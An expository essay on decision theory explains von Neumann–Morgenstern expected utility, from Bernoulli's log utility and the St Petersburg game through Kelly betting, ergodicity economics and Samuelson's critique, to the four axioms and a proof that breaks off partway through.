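# Whether rationality requires maximising expected utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense

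## Preferences, lotteries and utility scales

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational person chooses when she is uncertain what each option will lead to. Its rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists often use the theory to describe and predict what people do, and many of its predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, those failures leave open the philosophers' question of whether people should choose by expected utility. Any answer depends on what "utility" means. The classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar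 Morgenstern instead derived utility numbers from a person's preferences between gambles, and most decision theorists now use the word in a similar sense.

A walker is about to set out when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If she takes an umbrella, she is sure to stay dry but will have an awkward object to carry. Leaving it at home is a gamble, with a 40 per cent chance of a dry walk with her hands free and a 60 per cent chance of a soaking. From the advice to choose the option with the higher expected utility, she learns how to combine these chances with numbers for the three outcomes, but not where to get the numbers, even though her choice depends on them.

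### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in every respect the chooser cares about. The walker's three outcomes are getting wet, staying dry with the umbrella, and staying dry with free hands. If she would also mind ruining a borrowed coat, "wet" is too coarse, and the description must include what happens to the coat. Her concerns need not be selfish. Some people prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, or would die to save a child, and utilities can represent these preferences like any others.

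A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Decision theorists usually start from the weaker relation "ranks at least as high as" and use it to define preference and indifference. A person prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A, and she is indifferent if she ranks each at least as high as the other. A person who cannot compare two options is not indifferent between them, because indifference is a judgement that they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who might be unable to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

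Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify it with choice, or with a disposition to choose. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable, which then explains the choice. But a person's choice may not match her judgement. If she is indifferent between two options and picks one at random, she looks as if she prefers it. She may also take an apple over a banana only because she thinks the banana is wax. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that an offer can change what a person believes. Suppose somebody offers her a choice between certain peace in Syria and a gamble that gives a one-in-four chance of peace in Syria and otherwise the ability to play the piano. Hearing this offer would greatly change her beliefs about the world, so her choice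 would be poor evidence of how she ranked the options beforehand.

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a known probability, where the probabilities add up to one. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery, and so is taking it, because a sure outcome counts as a lottery in which one outcome has probability one.

Requiring known probabilities excludes many choices. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, they know from calculation or past statistics how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. Under uncertainty, they generally cannot form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on the number 5 wins with probability 1/37. Stefánsson, in *The Economics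 and Philosophy of Risk*, contrasts the wheel with a bet on a football match, whose result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets a red card. The bettor may know that the player got one in a tenth of all past games but not know the player's mood today.

It is debatable whether even roulette has known probabilities. If the wheel is deterministic, the ball has probability one of landing where it will land and zero of landing anywhere else. Stefánsson therefore counts a probability as known when the chooser finds it suitable to act as if she knew it. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99 per cent of a million patients like her can reasonably act on that figure, though her own true chance may be unknowable, and the walker can treat a forecast in the same way. Knight thought the distinction between known and unknown probabilities made no difference to conduct in a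 single case, because the person expresses her estimate as odds anyway.

The case for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility starts with choices under risk, where the probabilities are taken as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on interpreting probability as long-run frequency because they did not want the measure of a person's utility to depend on that person's guesses about chances. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) extended the approach to choices without known probabilities. He derived both a probability function for a person's beliefs and a utility function for her desires from her preferences among acts. If her preferences obey his axioms, she ranks acts by their expected utility, calculated with these personal probabilities.

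For a lottery L with outcomes o₁, …, oₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and with U as any assignment of utilities to outcomes, the definition of expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ).

### What the numbers have to mean

Every numerical measure reflects both facts about the thing measured and conventions, such as the choice of unit. A pencil 19 centimetres long is also 7.48 inches long, so whether its length is a whole number depends on the unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern separated fact from convention by asking which changes to the numbers preserve all the information.

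The only permissible change to a scale of length is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. This preserves ratios, so an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in one unit is four times as long in every unit. Length is therefore measured on a ratio scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros as well as different units, so converting between them does not preserve ratios. For example, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The conversion does preserve ratios of differences. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and each is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. A scale with an arbitrary zero and unit is called an interval scale, and its values can be multiplied by any positive constant and have any constant added to them.

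Mohs' scale of mineral hardness carries much less information because it is an ordinal scale, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. One mineral gets a higher number than another if it can scratch the other and the other cannot scratch it. Talc has 1 and topaz has 8, but replacing every number H with 36 to the power H would lose no information.

A quantity can move from one kind of scale to another as people learn more about it. When people could say only that one body was warmer than another, temperature was ordinal. Gas thermometers gave it an interval scale, and thermodynamics later gave it an absolute zero and therefore a ratio scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that utility was in a similar situation. They were writing against "ordinalist" economists, who held that choices reveal only an order. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the ordinalists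 argued, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences no better than 100, 0 and −8.

If the ordinalists were right that utilities represent only the order of a person's preferences, the rule of maximising expected utility would fail, as the walker's case shows. Suppose that she likes a dry walk with free hands best and a soaking least. We could represent her order, from worst to best, by the numbers 0, 5 and 10, or equally by 2, 4 and 8.

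| Wet | Dry with umbrella | Dry with free hands | Expected utility of taking the umbrella | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

With utilities of 0, 5 and 10 she should take the umbrella, and with 2, 4 and 8 she should leave it. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, both sets represent the same preferences, so the advice depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The same problem arises when neither option is certain. An even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 or 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second average to 5, which makes the second option better.

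A little algebra isolates what the two rows disagree about. Let d be the chance of dry weather. Leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility exactly when

d > [U(dry with umbrella) − U(wet)] / [U(dry with free hands) − U(wet)].

The right-hand side is 1/2 with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and 1/3 with utilities of 2, 4 and 8. The actual chance of dry weather is 0.4, which lies between them, so the two sets of utilities lead to different choices. The utilities affect the decision only through this ratio of differences, which can be any number between zero and one on an ordinal scale but is fixed on an interval scale.

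An interval scale is also sufficient. If someone replaces every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, then every expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b, because the probabilities add to one, and the order of the options doesn't change. For example, multiplying the walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 by four and adding one gives 1, 21 and 41. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 21 and leaving it has 17, so she still takes it. She doesn't need to know whether walking with her hands free is twice as good as walking with an umbrella.

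Because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, utilities do not show how good an outcome is in absolute terms, or whether it is better for one person than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both rank a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and who both find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The same utilities represent both people's preferences. Yet for one the destinations may range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. Their preferences would not reveal this difference even if they agreed about every possible lottery. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption.

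### Three claims under one slogan

The claim that rational people maximise expected utility can mean that they deliberate by calculating. They write down utilities and probabilities, multiply, add, and take the option with the larger total. Few defences of the theory need so strong a claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected the objection that ordinary people do not measure their utilities exactly and conduct their affairs "in a sphere of considerable haziness". They replied that the same is true of how people deal with light, heat and muscular effort, which physicists still had to measure. A walker who goes by habit may make exactly the choices that maximise her expected utility, while another who does the sums every morning with freshly guessed utilities may make a series of choices that no single set of numbers fits.

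A weaker claim is that a rational person's preferences fit some expectation formula. On this view, the preferences between lotteries come first, and the utilities are whatever numbers give the preferred lottery the higher average. Decision theorists therefore say only that a person "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. Stefánsson explains that the numbers are a way of describing her preferences and need not correspond to anything she recognises in herself. Savage defined a utility as a function that "arithmetizes the relation of preference among acts", and remarked that people still sometimes confused it with an older economic notion of utility in riskless situations.

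The walker cannot fail this test with a single choice between the umbrella and the gamble, because suitable numbers exist whichever option she takes, but she can fail it over several choices. Suppose she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent but leaves it at home when the chance is 70 per cent, and the three outcomes are the same on both days. For any numbers to fit, the gamble with the 70 per cent chance of rain must have a higher expected utility than the umbrella, and the umbrella a higher one than the gamble with the 60 per cent chance. That is possible only if a soaking has more utility than a dry walk with free hands, and she ranks them the other way round. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the conditions under which some set of numbers fits all of a person's preferences between lotteries.

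The remaining claim is that a rational person maximises the expectation of a quantity that already exists. On this view, each outcome contains some amount of pleasure, satisfaction or good, whether or not anybody gambles. Maximising the probability-weighted average of that amount is a substantive policy, and the walker can sensibly ask for a reason to adopt it. She might know precisely how unpleasant a soaking is and still want to guard against it more than this policy would require. If she does so consistently, some set of numbers may fit her preferences perfectly without being the amounts of pleasure in the outcomes. Moving from the claim about fit to the claim about an existing quantity therefore requires the extra premise that the function which fits a person's preferences is her true utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this premise as a separate step in the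 argument from the theorem.

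## Classical utility and the case for averaging it

Mathematicians averaged money before they averaged utility. In the 1650s they began to price gambles by their expected payoff, which is the average of the money prizes weighted by their probabilities. Christiaan Huygens, who published the first treatise on the subject in 1657, imagined a person who hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other and lets somebody else choose a hand. Huygens valued the choice at five shillings. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, most scholars in the field accepted this rule between 1660 and 1710.

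### Bernoulli's utility of wealth

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had himself defended the rule, described a dice game for which it gave an absurd price. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and his version is now known as the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected payoff:

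½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum is infinite, so by Huygens's rule Paul should pay any price to play. But Nicolaus thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli valued a gamble by its "mean utility", the average of what the prizes are worth to the person taking it, rather than by its average payoff in money. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of nothing or 20,000 ducats. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought that the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The prizes are the same, but a given sum makes more difference to the poor man.

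Bernoulli assumed that a small gain dx adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth x a person already has, so dv = b·dx/x for some constant b. Utility is then a logarithm of wealth, v(x) = b log x plus a constant, and doubling a fortune adds the same utility whether the fortune is large or small. He counted the power to earn as part of wealth, so even a beggar has some. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty on condition that he never begged or worked again. Bernoulli also allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom and values them more than a poorer man would.

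If utility is the logarithm of wealth, comparing average utilities is the same as comparing geometric means of final wealth. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin ends with 50 or 150. The ordinary average is 100, but the geometric mean is √(50 × 150), or about 87, so for him the bet is as bad as a certain loss of 13 ducats. If he starts with 200 ducats, the same bet costs him only a little over six. Bernoulli used this method to explain why merchants buy insurance at more than the expected loss. If five ships in a hundred sink, a cargo worth 10,000 rubles has an expected loss of 500. A merchant should still pay 800 to insure it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 should accept, because both gain in average utility.

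The St Petersburg game also gets a finite value. By Bernoulli's calculation it is worth exactly two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, and about six to someone with a thousand. Cramer had suggested ten years earlier that satisfaction might grow with the square root of money, which put the fair price below three ducats. (Prizes that grow much faster than by doubling can make even expected logarithmic utility infinite, which later led some economists to require bounded utility.)

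Bernoulli argued carefully for the shape of his utility curve, but he took the averaging from the older theory. He described his rule as a paraphrase of the accepted principle, with utility in place of money. He therefore left open the question of why anyone should average.

### Can anyone measure it?

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick understood utility as pleasure or happiness of every kind, not only the benefit of having money. Like Bernoulli's utility of wealth, this is a classical utility, an amount v that an outcome has whether or not anybody gambles on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that rationality may not require people to pursue pleasure, or any other single good. If utility also covers knowledge, friendship and health, there may be no uniquely correct way to trade these off. It is hard to say whether an ascetic monk's life contains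 more good than a happy libertine's, but assigning a number to each life implies an answer.

In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras made marginal utility, the extra utility of one more unit of a good, the basis of the theory of prices. Historians usually say that they took utility to be fully measurable, but *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists* questions this. Moscati writes that most economists between the 1870s and the 1910s also accepted Bernoulli's theory of gambling, though with some reservations.

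Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave up measurable utility, and Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rebuilt the theory of demand without it. Pareto had proved that choices among baskets of goods reveal only an order. Five successively better baskets could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with equal steps, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, with growing steps, so on an ordinal scale it makes no sense to ask whether marginal utility is falling. Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just make up for losing a small unit of another. That was enough for a theory of prices, but not for Bernoulli's explanation, which depended on a ducat adding less utility to a large fortune than to a small one. By the early 1940s few economists still supported expected utility.

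Pareto's proof concerns what people's choices among sure things can reveal, and people may make further judgements. Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* ("On the Measurability of Utility"), started from a person who can rank improvements as well as outcomes. She can judge, for instance, whether going from a soaking to a dry walk with an umbrella is a bigger improvement than going from there to a dry walk with free hands. Write [x, y] for the improvement from y to x. The aim is to find numbers v such that [x, y] is at least as great as [z, w] exactly when

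v(x) − v(y) ≥ v(z) − v(w).

Alt proved that such numbers exist under a long list of conditions. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (Hosoya 2021) shows that three are enough if the person can rank all improvements and can move gradually from any outcome to any other, as with quantities of goods. First, her rankings of outcomes and of improvements must agree, so that x is at least as good as y exactly when moving to x is at least as great an improvement as moving to y from the same starting point. Second, if the improvement from y to x equals the one from w to z, then the improvement from z to x must equal the one from w to y. Third, her ranking of improvements must be continuous, without sudden jumps. The resulting numbers are unique except for their zero and unit, so v is an interval scale, constructed without using lotteries.

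In principle she could build the scale by halving. She gives a bad outcome 0 and a good one 1, then gives ½ to an outcome that divides the improvement between them into two equal steps. Repeating this yields ¼, ¾ and finer values. The method would also decide between the two sets of numbers for the walker in the umbrella example. With 0, 5 and 10 her two improvements are equal, while with 2, 4 and 8 the second is twice as great as the first. It also restores the meaning of Bernoulli's claim that going from 100 ducats to 200 is a greater improvement than going from 200 to 300.

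An ordinalist can still doubt that people make such judgements reliably, or that others can check them. In *Austrian Debates on Utility Measurement from Menger to Hayek*, Moscati (2013) finds that most Austrian economists between the wars thought utility was ordinal but conceded that individuals can rank differences of utility. Oskar Morgenstern was among those who discussed the question. We can also test such judgements by observing choices. Somebody who owns a toaster and a floor polisher might have to choose between swapping the toaster for a waffle iron and swapping the polisher for a blender. Her choice indicates which swap she thinks is the greater improvement, but only if the value of each appliance to her does not depend on which others she has. Anyone who trusts such judgements can therefore keep the classical notion despite the ordinalist objection, though the evidence for it is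 weaker than the evidence for a plain order of preference.

### The long-run argument

Even a perfect scale of pleasure would not give the walker a reason to average it. One traditional reason is that averaging pays in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits a version of it to the probability theorist William Feller (1968). Its premises can be set out as follows:

- The person faces the same kind of gamble many times, and the result of one trial does not affect the probabilities in another.
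- Each gamble has a finite expected utility, μ.
- Utilities add up across trials, and she wants the largest total.
- If one policy is almost certain to give a larger total than another, she should follow it.

The mathematics comes from the law of large numbers. In its weak form, the probability that her average utility over n trials lies within any chosen distance ε of μ approaches one as n grows. In its strong form, her average converges to μ with probability one, so it eventually comes within ε of μ and stays there. If policy A has a higher expected utility than policy B, and ε is less than half the difference, then after enough trials both averages will very probably be within ε of their expected values, and A's average will be higher.

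The walker can use this argument if her pleasures are 0, 5 and 10 and the chance of a dry day is 40 per cent. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 every day, and leaving it gives her 4 on average. For her to do at least as well without the umbrella, at least half the days must be dry. The chance of that is 40 per cent over one day, about 37 per cent over ten days and under 3 per cent over a hundred. If she walks every day for years, she has a good reason to take the umbrella.

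Many choices are unlike hers, because people choose a career, a spouse or a place to live only a few times, and from different options each time. Somebody who leaves an umbrella at home once will get 0 or 10, never the 4 that is supposed to guide her. A defender of the argument may reply that a whole life is a long series of gambles, and that the law also holds for gambles of different kinds if they are independent and their variances stay below some limit. This reply works unless a few gambles dominate the total. But the choice of a career may matter more than thousands of decisions about umbrellas, and then the smaller gambles cannot average out its result.

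Trials can also affect one another. If a course of antibiotics fails to cure a patient, the next course is more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria may have spread through the body. The law of large numbers can still hold when trials are somewhat dependent, but a single cause that affects the whole series can make every trial go wrong.

Utilities that do not add across trials present a different problem. If money has diminishing marginal utility, winning a million dollars in each of ten games is worth less than ten times as much as winning it once, because how much each prize contributes depends on the others. The older notion of utility matters here because momentary pleasures can plausibly be added, since a pleasant walk yesterday takes nothing away from a pleasant walk today.

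The remaining gap is between high probability and certainty. Even in an endless series of fair coin tosses, every toss could land tails, although the probability of this is zero. Over any finite series, the probability of a bad total is small but positive. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, which has a probability of more than 99 per cent, but he could lose as much as $10,000.

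Samuelson proved that the colleague could not accept the series of 100 bets and also maximise expected utility, if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, he would rather not make the hundredth bet. The same reasoning then rules out the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. The condition about wealth is needed because someone who would accept the single bet once he was richer might reasonably accept a long series.

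The theorem assumes that people should maximise expected utility, so it cannot be used to support that rule. It does show that the premise about near certainty is weak. Samuelson considered a rule of choosing whichever option will more probably leave one better off. Someone following it would accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. They could also have circular preferences. If X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y is no bet, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain, they would prefer X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, they would also prefer Z to X, because Z does better unless the small gain and the small loss occur together, which has only about a one in four chance of happening.

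Anyone who relies on the long run must therefore explain why a small chance of a bad total does not matter. If we can ignore small probabilities, expected utility is wrong, because it gives every probability its full weight. If they matter only in proportion to their size, the explanation already uses the rule it was meant to justify.

### A bet that multiplies wealth

When a bet is repeated, how its gains and losses compound can matter as much as its average. Suppose a gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin, and her wealth rises by 50 per cent on heads and falls by 40 per cent on tails. The expected factor per toss is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But over a long run about half the tosses will be heads, and one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per toss is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5 per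 cent.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares this with a series in which the same coin adds 50 cents or takes away 40, however much money the gambler has. The two series give very different results after a hundred rounds, if she can borrow when her money runs out in the additive one.

| How the bet repeats | Average final wealth | Final wealth with 50 heads | Chance of finishing ahead |
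|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 cents or subtracts 40 | $6 | $6 | 86% |
| Multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 | about $131 | about half a cent | 14% |

The average is $131 because a few sequences of flips produce enormous fortunes. More than half of it comes from sequences with at least 71 heads, and the chance of getting one is less than one in 60,000.

The law of large numbers still holds for the multiplying bet, but it does not apply directly to her gains in dollars, because their size depends on her current wealth. It applies to changes in the logarithm of her wealth, which are log 1.5 or log 0.6 in every round however rich she is. Their average is negative, so her wealth tends to zero with probability one. The long-run argument therefore supports averaging whatever quantity behaves the same way in every round, which here is the change in log wealth. Bernoulli would have rejected the bet after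 a single calculation, because the geometric mean, which he used for the player with a hundred ducats, is √(1.5 × 0.6) here, and that is less than 1.

### Kelly, Peters and Gell-Mann, and Samuelson

In 1956 John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much a gambler should stake when she can bet repeatedly on favourable terms. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* gives the example of a bet at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. To maximise her expected wealth, the gambler must stake everything in each round. After ten rounds her expected wealth is about six times what she began with, but the chance that she has anything left is 0.6 per cent. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, the growth rate is

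g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

This is greatest when f is 0.2, which makes her wealth grow by about 2 per cent in a typical round. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* notes that for a double-or-nothing coin with a probability p of winning, where p is at least one half, the Kelly criterion is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. The gambler with the 1.5 and 0.6 coin need not refuse it altogether if she can choose how much to stake. By Kelly's method she should risk a quarter of her wealth each round. Each round then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and it typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round.

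A gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will end up richer than someone who keeps to a different fraction, with a probability that approaches one as the number of bets grows. This fact about wealth doesn't depend on any view about pleasure or satisfaction. Whether it gives her a reason to bet this way depends on what she wants.

Peters and Gell-Mann went further, proposing to define rationality as maximising the growth of wealth averaged over time. An expected value is an average over many imagined copies of the gambler, they argued, and she cannot share money with the copies. It indicates what will happen to her only if the quantity is "ergodic", meaning that its average over time settles at its expected value. Changes in dollars have this property when bets add, and changes in log wealth have it when bets multiply. On their account, the logarithm describes how wealth grows, and Bernoulli's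 psychological curve is unnecessary. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters concedes that Bernoulli did not reason this way, since he also accepted Cramer's square root, which has no such connection with growth.

The proposal is narrow. Peters and Gell-Mann considered only a person whose sole concern in the gamble is money. They said that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, and called the idea of such a gamble ill-conceived because any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. That is a fair point about someone who bets her house, but it does not help a person whose decision is really unlike any other, or the walker, whose soakings do not compound from day to day.

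Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, show that the two theories agree when a person's utility function is the one that makes growth ergodic, and suggest that people's attitudes to risk may therefore depend on their circumstances. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants' choices were close to logarithmic utility when gains and losses were multiplicative, and close to linear utility when they were additive. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the approach has produced few testable implications. The experiment tests at least one, but evidence of how people bet would not establish how they should bet.

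In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson granted that over a long enough series of investments, someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost surely end up richer than he will by acting on his own tastes for risk. But he argued in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* that this does not make that strategy best for him, however long the series. His counterexample is a person whose utility is a power of her final wealth. Because the rounds are independent, her expected utility after n rounds is a product of n identical terms, so the stake that is best for one round is best for any number of rounds.

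Cramer's square-root utility illustrates the disagreement. A gambler who maximises the expected square root of her wealth should stake half of it on each round of the 1.5 and 0.6 coin, twice Kelly's stake. Each round then multiplies her wealth by 1.25 or 0.8. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, equal numbers of heads and tails leave her wealth unchanged, so her typical wealth never grows. After a hundred rounds, the Kelly gambler has a 69 per cent chance of being richer than she is, and this chance approaches one as the rounds continue. But her expected utility is about 17 per cent higher than with Kelly's stake, because her gains in utility from the rare sequences with many heads outweigh her losses in the others.

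Ziemba (2016) replies in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that Kelly's method has practical merits, since it maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a distant target. He also lists its faults, such as extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very favourable. An investor who cares about medians and targets has reason to use the method. But Samuelson's gambler can care about something else, however long she plays, without making any error about probabilities.

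Samuelson's own case is incomplete in a similar way. He shows that growth is the wrong aim for a person who wants to maximise the expected utility of her final wealth, but a follower of Kelly can ask why anyone should want that. If her utility is classical, meaning the amount of satisfaction each level of wealth would give her, she still needs a reason to average it, and that reason must hold even for a gamble she will face only once.

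## How von Neumann and Morgenstern construct utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for numbers whose averages would rank lotteries in the order a person prefers them. If such numbers exist, averaging them needs no separate justification, because they are chosen so that their averages match the person's preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the construction of utility as a problem of measurement. An interval scale needs more than the order of preference that the ordinalists accepted. Pareto had pointed out that comparisons of improvements would be enough, and Alt used them, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that reproducible observations could settle whether two differences in utility were equal. They relied instead on people's ability to combine prospects with probabilities. Anybody who can imagine a holiday in Bangkok and one in Amsterdam can also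 imagine an even chance of each.

They compared this operation to finding the centre of gravity of two weights, which lies between them at a point that depends on how heavy each one is. Write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that leads to L with probability p and otherwise to M. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numbers that are higher for preferred lotteries and that also satisfy

u(pL + (1 − p)M) = p·u(L) + (1 − p)·u(M).

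The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a similar idea in 1926, but he wanted to derive both a person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences. This is harder than von Neumann's task, where the probabilities in the lotteries are given, and Ramsey did not prove his result in full. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, von Neumann's mathematical result is already recognisable in papers on generalised averages that Nagumo and Kolmogorov published in 1930.

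### The four axioms

Modern textbooks usually state the theory with four axioms. L, M and N can be any lotteries over a given set of outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. L ≽ M means that the person ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M that she prefers L, and L ∼ M that she is indifferent.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | She can rank any two lotteries, if only as a tie. |
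| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Her rankings form a single order, without cycles. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some probability p | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one ranked between them. |
| Independence | For every N and every p above zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. |

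Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. By independence, she must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The chance of Cardiff is the same in both, so it cannot affect which is better.

The independence axiom has to be stated with "if and only if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* both state only one half of it, that if L ≽ M then the mixture with L ranks at least as high as the mixture with M. This is slightly too weak to guarantee that utilities exist. For example, a traveller who wants only some hope of seeing Cardiff is indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of Cardiff and a certainty of it, but prefers either to Amsterdam for sure. Her preferences satisfy the other three axioms and this half of independence. Yet no utilities fit them, because the expected utility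 of a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff changes in proportion to the chance of Cardiff, so it cannot jump as soon as there is any chance and then stay level. Her preferences violate the other half of the axiom, that if the mixture with L ranks at least as high as the mixture with M then L ≽ M.

The theorem also depends on an assumption about compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose a coin toss gives the traveller either Amsterdam or a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Her overall chance of Cardiff is ½ × ¾ = ⅜. The assumption, known as reduction, is that she values this arrangement exactly as much as a single draw with a ⅜ chance of Cardiff and a ⅝ chance of Amsterdam. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists reduction as a fifth condition. Authors who define a lottery as a list of final outcomes with their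 probabilities don't need to list it, because the two arrangements are then the same lottery.

### The theorem

For a finite set of outcomes, and given reduction, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has two parts:

- A person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).
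- If u is one such function, then the others are exactly the functions au + b, where a is positive.

One direction of the first part is easy to prove. If a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some u, then her preferences are complete and transitive because the order of numbers is. Continuity holds because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N takes every value between EU(N) and EU(L) as p rises from zero to one. Independence holds because mixing L and M with the same N multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, which is positive, so the difference keeps its sign.

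Anyone who thinks a rational person may have preferences that no assignment of utilities fits must therefore reject reduction or at least one of the axioms. This is why the later debate is largely about individual axioms.

### The proof

The other direction takes more work. We replace every lottery with an equally good one whose only prizes are the best and worst outcomes, then compare the chances of getting the best outcome. Let the outcomes be o₁, …, oₙ.

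1. By completeness and transitivity, the person can rank the outcomes from a best one, T, to a worst one, W. If T and W tie, independence makes her indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function fits. Otherwise, set u(T) = 1 and u(W) = 0.

2. Let S(p) be the lottery that gives T with probability p and W with probability 1 − p. If p is greater than q, then S(p) ≻ S(q). Both lotteries give T with a probability of at least q and W with a probability of at least 1 − p. They differ only in the remaining probability, p − q, which goes to T in one and to W in the other. Since T ≻ W, independence makes S(p) better.

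3. By continuity, each outcome oᵢ is exactly as good as S(p) for some p. By step 2, only one value of p will do. Let u(oᵢ) be that value.

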